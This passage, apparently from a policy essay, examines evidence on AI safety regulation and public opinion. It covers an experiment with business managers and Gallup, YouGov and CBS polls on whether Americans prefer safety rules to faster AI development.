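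This is the best direct evidence against the argument from trust, but it has limits. The managers were reacting to rules that might apply to their own businesses. Hospital managers who read about new duties for hospitals expect added costs, but they may feel safer buying OpenAI's models if they learn that OpenAI must test them. The experiment also measured intentions and took place before ChatGPT made the technology familiar. Whether duties on frontier developers would increase adoption remains largely untested.

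### What Americans say when asked to choose

The clearest poll on the trade-off comes from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness. In April and May 2025, they asked roughly 3,100 American adults whether they preferred maintaining government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and nine percent chose speed.

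An earlier YouGov poll of about 1,000 voters, in July 2023, had a similar result, with 72 percent preferring to slow AI development down and 8 percent to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned that poll. A campaigning group can influence answers through its choice of questions, so the Gallup result is more persuasive, especially since Gallup's partner wants the United States to win the competition with China.

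Neither poll included information about how much slower development would be or what people would lose. Someone who supports safety rules in general might object to a 90-day wait for a better medical model but readily support a 30-day one. "Data security" also covers worries about privacy and fraud that have little to do with frontier risks. The polls therefore give politicians good reason to think that safety duties are popular, but they don't show which duties the public would accept or how much delay and other losses it would tolerate for them.

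CBS News reported in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not make sure that AI is used appropriately. Some may want stricter rules, while others may doubt that the government could write good ones.
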